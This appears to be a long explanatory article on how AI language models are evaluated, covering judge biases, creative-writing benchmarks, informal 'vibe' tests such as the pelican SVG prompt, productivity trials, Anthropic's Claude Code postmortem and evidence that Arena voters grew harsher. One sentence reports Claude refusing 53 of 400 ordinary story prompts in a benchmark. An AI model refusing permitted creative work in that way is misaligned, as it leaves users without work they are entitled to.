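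Judges' bias towards models from their own family varies in size, and some judges show the reverse. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had large models judge feedback written by smaller models from the same families. Compared with the other judges, Google's Gemma raised its relative's win rate by 3.8 percentage points and Meta's Llama by 2.6, while Alibaba's Qwen lowered its relative's by 2.8. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families. The usual precaution is to use judges from several companies and leave out any related to a model being judged, but this doesn't correct for preferences that all the judges share.

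### One trait colouring the rest

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when one impression influences every score, as when a teacher gives an essay extra marks for argument because the handwriting is neat. Rubrics make this more likely because the judge usually scores all the qualities together. An evaluator could test for it by damaging a single quality and seeing which scores fall. Xia and colleagues produced suitable material when they had a model rewrite only the ending of a story so that the plot no longer made sense. If the score for prose style also drops, the judge is showing a halo effect. Scoring each quality in a separate request should reduce the effect.

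There is little evidence that the halo effect is stronger in model judges than in people. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, human ratings of creativity correlated with ratings of all ten other qualities, and more strongly than the model judge's did. Those qualities may really go together, or people may also have let their impression of one quality affect their ratings of the others. The model judge's correlations are also hard to interpret because it gave many perfect scores.

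### Random and systematic errors

How much harm these errors do depends on whether they are random. Suppose readers prefer model A's stories to model B's 60% of the time, and a judge picks the story that readers prefer in 73% of pairs, with its errors falling at random. It will credit A with 73% of the pairs that A deserved to win, plus 27% of the pairs that A deserved to lose:

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 0.546

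A judge that is right 73% of the time reports a win rate of about 55% for model A when the true figure is 60%. On Arena's scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 32. A is still ahead, but the researcher needs roughly 450 comparisons instead of 100 to detect the lead. A researcher who knows the judge's accuracy can recover the true win rate: (0.546 − 0.27) / 0.46 = 0.60.

Now suppose that readers prefer A only 40% of the time, but A writes ornate prose and the judge has a weakness for it. The judge is right in 94% of the pairs that A should win and in 59% of the pairs that B should win. Its overall accuracy is still 73%, but it reports this win rate for A:

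0.40 × 0.94 + 0.60 × 0.41 = 0.622

The worse model now appears to win 62% of the time, and more comparisons would only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong result. An accuracy figure like the ones from *LitBench* therefore cannot show whether a judge will rank models correctly, because that depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong.

Katoch and colleagues object to leaderboards that respond to bias by running more comparisons. They propose a single statistical model that estimates the competitors' quality together with order bias, length bias, and a judge's severity and preference for its own work. This model can remove the effect of anything the researchers have thought to measure, but it can't show whether readers share a judge's preference for metaphors, because that requires data from readers. *DIAL* (2026) first estimates how order affects several judges, then uses a limited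 number of human comparisons to bring their verdicts closer to people's.

### EQ-Bench and its critics

EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public ranking created by Samuel Paech, relies on a model judge. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, the third version has 32 prompts, on subjects such as humour, romance and unusual points of view, and each model responds to every prompt three times. The judge first scores each piece alone against a rubric. It then compares pieces by different models in pairs, and the results become a rating on an Elo scale. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, a blog post about the benchmark, explains that the rubric is poor at separating the best models, so the pairwise rating decides the ranking.

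Paech knew that judges differ. In 2024 EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* published Judgemark, a test in which candidate judges scored writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The results table had columns for how much each judge favoured its own writing and that of other models in its family.

Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's grader agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". If the grader was choosing between two texts, that is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. But "as little as" implies that this was the lowest of several results, and Surge AI does not give the others or the number of comparisons. The company also has an interest in the answer, because it provides human raters to companies such as Microsoft and runs a rival ranking, Hemingway-bench. It advertises its training data on the same page as that ranking.

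The company's examples are more informative than its percentage. One prompt asked for a story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. An expert counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of one response and complained that the story ended years after college. Several experts preferred the other response. The EQ-Bench grader rated the metaphor-heavy response higher on seven qualities, including coherence, originality and following the instructions. It rated the plainer response higher only on avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload". Those two scores reflected the excess, but the other seven outweighed them. For the angry mother's text to her partner, the grader credited the weaker response with clear organisation and transitions.

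Surge AI chose these examples, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. It is also unclear which version of the grader made the errors. Surge AI describes one based on Claude 3.7, while Wombatech describes a later one based on Claude Sonnet 4. Paech does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Lech Mazur's story benchmark

The independent developer Lech Mazur runs a story-writing benchmark that deals with several of these problems. Every story has to include ten required elements, including a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. Until April 2026, model judges scored each story out of 10. Mazur then retired those scores and based the ranking on pairwise comparisons.

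In the new version, several model judges compare two stories written for the same ten elements and rate which is better and by how much. Mazur measures how much the judges favour whichever story comes first and corrects the margins for it. For example, if the first story had an average advantage of 0.3 points regardless of which model wrote it, a margin of 1.0 in its favour would become 0.7. A statistical method similar to Bradley-Terry turns the corrected margins into one rating per model.

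The confidence intervals account for more uncertainty than most, because Mazur recalculates the ratings with random samples of both the judges and the stories. A model that only one judge likes will therefore have a wide interval. In the spring 2026 results, two versions of GPT-5.4 led the 23 models, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. Mazur disclosed that Claude had refused 53 of its 400 prompts and rated it on the stories it did write.

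Human readers have ranked some of these models very differently. GPT-5.2 came fifth in Mazur's ranking, ten places above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 145th in Arena's creative-writing ranking. The professional writers on Hemingway-bench found that it struggled with creative tasks, and they put two slightly older Gemini models first. The tests used different settings and prompts, and a story that must include ten set elements rewards careful planning more than most requests do. But the model judges may also share a bias toward GPT's prose that human readers don't have, and neither correcting for order nor resampling the judges would reveal it.

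## How do people test models informally, and what do they learn?

When published rankings disagree widely, as they do about GPT-5.2, users can try the models themselves. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they do this. That figure may be far too high for the general public, because the researchers recruited volunteers on social media sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly half of the respondents were AI specialists, another 47% did other technical work, and 92% used AI every day.

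Respondents mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared different models' outputs side by side. When judging these outputs, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with the way they work. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, Reddit threads, news articles and YouTube reviews. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests, then checked and corrected the results.

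Itzhak and colleagues conclude from the survey and the comparisons that people personalise both the prompt and the criteria they use to judge the responses. In an example from the technology site Tom's Guide, the tester used a prompt involving cooking and an audience with no technical background, and praised the responses for being intuitive and familiar. Another tester could have found both responses correct and preferred the more concise one.

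### Changing the user changes the winner

Itzhak and colleagues then automated the process to see how much personalisation matters. They described four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, each with their own preferences. A language model rewrote standard programming problems to suit each programmer. Pairs of models solved the original and rewritten problems, and model judges compared the solutions from that programmer's point of view. If only one solution passed the problem's automatic tests, it won outright. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything personal.

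These are GPT-5.1's win rates on 100 problems against two other OpenAI models, the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and the older GPT-4o:

| Opponent | Problems | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reworded | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
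| GPT-4o | Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | Reworded | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Personalised | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

Personal criteria had a large effect even when everyone used the same original problems. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time by the beginner's standards and 91% of the time by the advanced developer's. GPT-5.1 tended to write short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its solutions as a tutor would. When the problems were personalised too, the beginner preferred GPT-5.1, presumably because the new prompts specified the kind of answer a beginner wants. Rewording alone changed little. Some pairs of models were less sensitive to these changes. For example, the beginner preferred the larger of two Qwen3 models 54% of the time with or without personal prompts.

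Real users may differ less than this, because a model judge given a short description of a beginner may apply it more rigidly than a real beginner would. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were also two of the three judges of their own responses. GPT-5.1 rewrote the problems too, although the trends were mostly similar when a Qwen model did the rewriting. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the verdicts, which left out long responses and cases where the judges disagreed. The students agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original problems. They agreed less often on the personalised problems, but the sample included only eight of those comparisons, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The evidence that personal prompts can reverse a preference therefore comes almost entirely from model judges.

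### A pelican on a bicycle

Simon Willison asks every major new language model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture stored as code that describes lines and shapes, so a model that only writes text can produce one. The model has to determine where the wheels, frame, beak and legs belong. More than 150 of Willison's blog posts feature the pelican.

In September 2026, Willison had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle at five reasoning settings, from low to max, which control how much work the model does before it answers. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) compares the results with drawings by three older models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. He called Sol's best pelican "a bunch of abstract shapes" and thought every one of Astra's was better, including the one at the low setting, which cost 9.55 cents.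 Below the max setting, though, Astra didn't reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the bicycle frame.

The grid also gave Willison information he had not been looking for. Astra costs about twice as much per token as Sol, but it used far fewer tokens at each setting, so the difference in cost per drawing was smaller than the difference in price per token. Astra and Luna both counted the prompt as 16 tokens, while Sol and Terra counted it as 26, which made Willison wonder whether Astra and Luna were more closely related than OpenAI had disclosed.

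Willison called the grid "surprisingly useful", but he has also called the pelican test "deeply unscientific". Both descriptions seem fair. Anyone can check the costs and token counts, and Astra's lead over Sol is fairly convincing because it held at every setting. But Willison preferred Sol's drawing at the second-highest setting to its drawing at the highest, and with only one drawing from each, another attempt could easily reverse that result.

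### Can a famous prompt stay informative?

AI companies know about the pelican test. Willison (2026) spotted a pelican riding a bicycle in OpenAI's video introducing Astra to developers. A company could train a model to draw that one picture well and impress people who follow the test.

Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that trained its model for this test would get caught, because he would immediately try other animals on other vehicles. He also wrote that the best pelicans were still "laughably awful", so any special training was clearly not working. An OpenAI employee had also denied training for the test. Willison's point about awful pelicans is weaker now that Astra draws much better ones.

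Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, systematically ran the check with other animals, for about $80. He had seven models each draw all 48 combinations of eight animals and six vehicles three times, producing 1,008 pictures. A model judge scored each picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which some people had taken as a sign that models memorised the picture, but 81% of all the animals on bicycles also faced right.

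A pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated how much better each model drew it than expected, given the difficulty of the combination and the model's other drawings. The largest advantage was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, which could be due to chance. But the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage. It also compared each company with the average of all seven, so it could not detect special training that they had all done equally.

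Castillo points out that his method cannot detect whether a company trains its models on SVG drawings in general, as Google openly does. Such training would improve the otter on the skateboard as much as the pelican. The pelican was informative because few people would have thought of training a model to draw one, so a good drawing suggested broad ability. Once a company trains on drawings, a better pelican still shows that the model draws better, but it is weaker evidence of progress at anything else.

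### Few trials and chosen examples

Most informal tests involve only a few attempts. If two models are equally good and there are no ties, one or the other will win all three trials of a three-trial test a quarter of the time.

The risk grows when people choose their prompts after seeing the results. Someone who tries a dozen prompts and reports only the one that best separates two models may be reporting the luckiest result. Castillo made 21 estimates, covering each company's special skill at drawing pelicans, bicycles and the two together. Only one, an advantage for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at bicycles, passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the 21 tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be about 66%. Castillo reported all 21 estimates and treated the Gemini result as probable noise. If he had reported only that one, it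 would have seemed persuasive. Willison avoids this problem by using the same prompt every time.

The tests people publish are also a selective sample of the tests they run. Someone who finds that two models write equally good emails has little reason to post about it, while a spectacular success or failure can attract a large audience. Many uneventful tests are presumably missing from the 40 published comparisons that Itzhak and colleagues studied.

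Companies select their examples too. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra had found them for less than $2,000 each. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. The proofs are correct however many other attempts failed, so they show what the model can do, but not how often it succeeds. Someone who sees a published story or logo can't tell how often the model does that well either, because it could be the first attempt or the best of fifty.

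### Knowing the model's name

Vibe testers usually know which model they are using. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) measured how expectations affect people's opinions by having 162 people each work with one of six GPT and Claude models. Each person first saw a page with the model's supposed name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page accurately described the model for a third of them, but described a better model for another third and a worse one for the rest. A person using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe it was GPT-5. Everyone then recreated an image, wrote a message about a sales job and made up humorous phrases from sets of letters.

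People who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average before using it, compared with 4.79 among people who expected a worse one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's actual strength.

The quality of people's work also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved when the model exceeded expectations and when people came to feel more capable of doing the tasks with it. But a weak link with quality could have gone undetected, because the quality scores came from GPT-5 and had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings. The human raters agreed with each other no better.

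Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. That seems too broad for Arena, which hides the models' names until people have voted. The conclusion fits ordinary use much better, since subscribers normally see the model's name and may have read about its launch.

Even a star rating may change people's opinion of a model. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people in Britain a choice between two models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 participants who also saw energy ratings, which favoured the three-star model, 68 chose it. They were less satisfied than those who chose the five-star model (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The stars may not explain the whole difference, because people who choose the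 greener option may also be harder to please.

The evidence is more mixed when texts are labelled only as written by a person or by an AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which identical texts got far better ratings when labelled "Human" than when labelled "AI". But *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found little effect when 641 people rated relationship advice. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label, while advice written by people averaged 3.64 and 3.52. These differences did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance, and they were much smaller than GPT-4's 0.44-point advantage over the human advice. A second experiment, with 500 people, also found only limited evidence of bias against AI.

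The results may be mixed because "AI" no longer implies a particular level of quality, whereas "GPT-3.5" clearly implies an old and weak model. If so, a model's name could bias a vibe test more than knowing that AI wrote the text would. Names also affect models acting as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), a score for Claude's text fell from 60% to about 18% when the text was labeled as Gemini's.

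### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge how much a model helps them, even in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that studies AI capabilities. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

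The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so even at the low end they were wrong about the direction of the effect.

Such mistakes are easy to make because people rarely do the same task both with and without AI. The programmers had to compare the time they spent with a guess about how long the task would otherwise have taken.

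The slowdown result is now out of date, since the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a new trial that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

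Workers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

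*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) reports a pilot that didn't require anyone to work without AI. Participants all had to make the same model-training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot shows that the newer model was much more useful for this task, without relying on anyone's impression of it, but doesn't show how either model compares with having no AI.

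### The case for trying it yourself

The programmers in METR's study misjudged something they could not observe: how long their tasks would have taken without AI. A solicitor who tests a model on three client letters has an easier job, because the solicitor can read the letters, knows the clients and will have to sign the result. Expectations about the model may still influence the solicitor's judgement, but the solicitor can see missing facts or a tone that would offend the client, whichever model wrote the letter.

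A personal test can also cover qualities that no benchmark measures. Respondents to the survey by Itzhak and colleagues most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their workflow and style. They also mentioned clarity, trust, consistency and the handling of ambiguous requests. A general benchmark could measure some of these qualities, but not whether a letter sounds as if it came from a particular law firm.

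A model's performance on a person's own work can also differ sharply from its general ranking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

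## When users say a model has got worse, has the model changed or have they?

A solicitor who liked a model's letters in March may find them careless by June. The company may have changed the product, the solicitor may have come to expect more, or the June letters may just be an unlucky batch. Any of these would produce the same complaint, and more than one can be true.

Complaints rarely contain enough information to show whether the model or the user has changed. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes ignored instructions, lost context and a lack of depth, comparing the model with their memory of it at launch. The user also noticed that the model often reasoned for only two or three seconds before answering, which is a more useful observation because anyone can time it.

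### When the product changes

What users call "the model" has several parts. The weights are the numbers learned in training. Inference software runs them on the company's servers. The harness is the surrounding set of instructions, memory, tools and default settings that shape what the user gets. The company can change any of these without renaming the product.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave early evidence of changes to the model behind ChatGPT in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They compared its March and June 2023 versions and found that the two behaved differently on several tasks.

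The main objection to reading this as decline is that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. Suppose a new version starts putting formatting marks around its code. A test that tries to run the whole response will now fail, even though the code is as good as before. A model could also score lower because it has become more cautious about questions it can still answer. This is a good objection to claims that a model has become less capable, but users whose software depended on the old format still have a problem.

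In August 2025 Anthropic confirmed a loss of quality that this objection doesn't cover. Willison (2025) quotes its notice that an update to the inference software had made Claude Opus 4.1's responses to some requests worse for 56.5 hours from 25 August. He found this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, and because Anthropic had said that it never changes a model's weights without changing the version number. An update to the inference software can make responses worse without breaking that promise. Willison also quotes a notice that a separate bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September.

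After these notices, Anthropic published a postmortem in which it blamed the problems on three infrastructure bugs. One bug affected TPUs, Google's AI chips, and sometimes made the software discard the best candidate for the next token. A model writes one token at a time, so a fault like this can spoil its text without any change to the weights. Programmers were still arguing about the postmortem on Hacker News in January 2026, in a thread that frontpage reproduces.

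In the postmortem, Anthropic also said that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Some people in the thread distrusted the wording, since it ruled out only the listed reasons. Another pointed out that a promise about the model does not guarantee the results, a distinction that became important a few months later.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around the model. The weights had not changed, and neither had the API, through which other companies' software uses the models.

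| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

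The same document says that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the weights, and users could switch back to high effort at any time. But the company knew that its new default effort level would give most people slightly weaker output, which to a user is a worse product.

The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug in a change meant to save money and time. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning in the conversation, so that it can see later why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of the conversation, which reduces the computation needed for the next message, but discards this copy after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session means processing everything again. In an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, a user returns after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and uses up a significant part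 of their allowance on one message (InfoQ, 2026).

Anthropic's remedy was meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the servers reprocess much of the conversation each time, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

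The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more.

Anthropic made all three changes to save time or tokens. Fortune (2026) expected the admission to add to speculation that the company was short of computing power, since it had also suffered outages as usage grew. The postmortem is consistent with a shortage, but Anthropic could also have made the changes without one, because users dislike waiting.

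### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March and at first could not tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither the company's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had two of its own models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

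The bug also required a session that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. But such sessions were routine for Willison (2026), who had 11 open when he read the postmortem, had already closed dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test that runs without a break would not have reproduced the conditions in which he did most of his work.

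The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction at once. If that means three more failures in every hundred tasks, hardly any user could have noticed it reliably.

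Anthropic says that users who sent reports from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the faults. An engineer can run such an example on the old and new versions and see where the outputs differ, which isn't possible with a general complaint that Claude feels lazy.

The most detailed public report seems to have come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to the technology blog Rentier Digital, on 2 April she posted records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, with the dates on which the tool's behaviour had changed. Two of the three faults were active at the time, and the postmortem came three weeks later.

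Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

### When the user's work changes

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025 and reached a much less clear-cut answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing causes and checking them one by one. OpenAI put all its employees on the same setup as its customers and traced individual complaints to the machine that had handled the request. It tested each type of hardware, the recent versions of the program and two months of changes to the prompts.

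The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Some of the decline was related to how people used Codex. When a conversation becomes too long, the program has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. In tests, performance fell as these summaries accumulated, and a growing share of sessions included them. Users were also connecting more outside tools, although Codex did better with simple setups in OpenAI's tests. A programmer could therefore be right that Codex did worse work in October than in September, even if it could still have done September's work just as well.

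A developer of a consumer AI product said in the Hacker News thread that users who say they are giving the model the same task as before may now be asking it to work on a program with another month of added complexity. The same could happen to a novelist who asks for help with chapter 30 in the same words that worked for chapter 2.

Later complaints about Codex did have a sudden cause. According to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI's head of Codex acknowledged on 15 May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had been working less well in the program for two days because of two bugs.

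### When the judges change

People may become harder to please even if the product and the tasks they give it stay the same. Testing this requires an unchanged product and a long series of verdicts from people who don't know which product they are judging. Arena's old records contain many such cases, and Chen and colleagues used them in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

The researchers started with a public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 blind votes in which both models were frozen, meaning unchanged after release. The frozen models were 33 dated versions that companies had published as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models with published weights, such as Llama 2 70B. They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model, such as gemini-pro. If verdicts on the same two frozen models become harsher, the cause should be the voters,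 their requests or the way the site presents and runs the models.

The measure of harshness was the share of votes for "both are bad". Chen and colleagues imagine that each voter has a minimum standard. The voter rejects both responses if even the better one falls short, and otherwise picks a winner. If the standard rises, the voter rejects more pairs, but their view of which response is better need not change.

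Simply plotting the share of "both are bad" votes by month would be misleading, because Arena showed different models at different times. The researchers therefore used a regression with fixed effects, which gives every pair of models its own base rate:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's base rate + monthly change × months since May 2023

If voters reject both responses 10% of the time for one pair of models and 30% for another, showing the second pair more often in 2024 raises the overall share of rejections even though nobody has become stricter. Giving each of the 2,231 pairs its own base rate removes this effect, so the monthly change depends only on how verdicts on the same two models move over time. Some versions of the analysis also add terms for features of the request.

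That change was a rise of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average of 17.1%. In 2024 alone, the rise was 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Voters' choices between the two responses barely changed in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the share won by the stronger model (the one with the higher Bradley-Terry score) had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change over those months. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months and only partly recovered, though there were few votes then and only a small set of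 models.

The models on Arena improved a lot over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet voters rejected both responses about as often as before, choosing "both are bad" in 19.4% of all battles at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end.

### Was it really the voters?

Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation in many ways to rule out other causes. These are some of the results:

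| Votes or method | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for features of the request and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English requests with one response per model | 1.30 |
| Both models dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Both models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Both models with stable response length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
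| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter, same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes of newcomers | 1.25 |

People might have started asking harder questions. Adjusting for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels, which a single model had applied to all the requests by the same criteria, hardly reduced the rise. But the log contains no text, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical requests. The closest substitute was a set of requests that the log marks as frequently repeated, where the rise was 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, too uncertain to confirm anything. The researchers also calculated that unmeasured features could explain the whole rise only if they mattered 36 times as much as the measured ones under a standard assumption, or 2.7 times as much under a much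 less favourable one.

A company can also change how it runs a frozen model, as Anthropic's bugs showed. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of responses. Only eight of the 40 models they checked counted as stable, and responses from Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9% a month although its weights could not have changed. Either the servers' settings changed or visitors were asking for different things. Rejections rose more slowly among the stable models, by 1.16 points a month, so such changes may account for part of the main result.

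Arena's page changed 56 times during the period, including 11 major changes. The share of rejections moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the major changes, and by the same amount at 36 arbitrary dates that the researchers used for comparison. The last week of the log was unusual, because daily traffic rose by almost a third on 7 August 2024 and the share of rejections rose sharply. Without that week, the monthly rise is 1.56 points.

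Ratings can also fall because enthusiasts arrive first and sceptics later. Comparing each voter's earlier and later votes tests for this. Among the 24,508 voters with votes at least a month apart, harshness rose slightly more than in the full data. Very few people judged the same pair again after more than a month, but those who did had also become harsher. Newcomers were harsher the later they arrived, even on their first recorded vote, which suggests they had picked up higher standards elsewhere.

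A single impressive response doesn't seem to be enough to raise someone's standards. The researchers could test this because Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, and they found that visitors were no harsher in their next verdict after seeing a strong model. If experience with better AI is what raises people's standards, it does so gradually.

Finally, Chen and colleagues checked whether the trend was the same for all models. For each of 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes, they estimated how harsh voters were in each month from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted that estimate from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The number of models that seemed to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three, and one now seemed to be getting better.

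This is strong evidence against 17 separate declines. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because subtracting the shared trend would also remove any other influence the models shared, such as harder requests. Attributing the trend to the voters therefore depends on the other checks.

### What rising standards can explain

In this research, "the same voter" means the same network address. An office or a family may share one address, and a person who moves between home and work uses several. Some of the apparent change within a voter could therefore come from different people voting from the same address. People who return to a site for comparing chatbots are also unusually interested in AI, so the general public's standards may rise more slowly.

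The data can't show whether voters wanted better responses or had become better at spotting faults. They also can't show that progress in AI caused the change. The average strength of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over those months, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the data equally well. All of the votes are more than two years old, and standards may have risen faster or levelled off since then.

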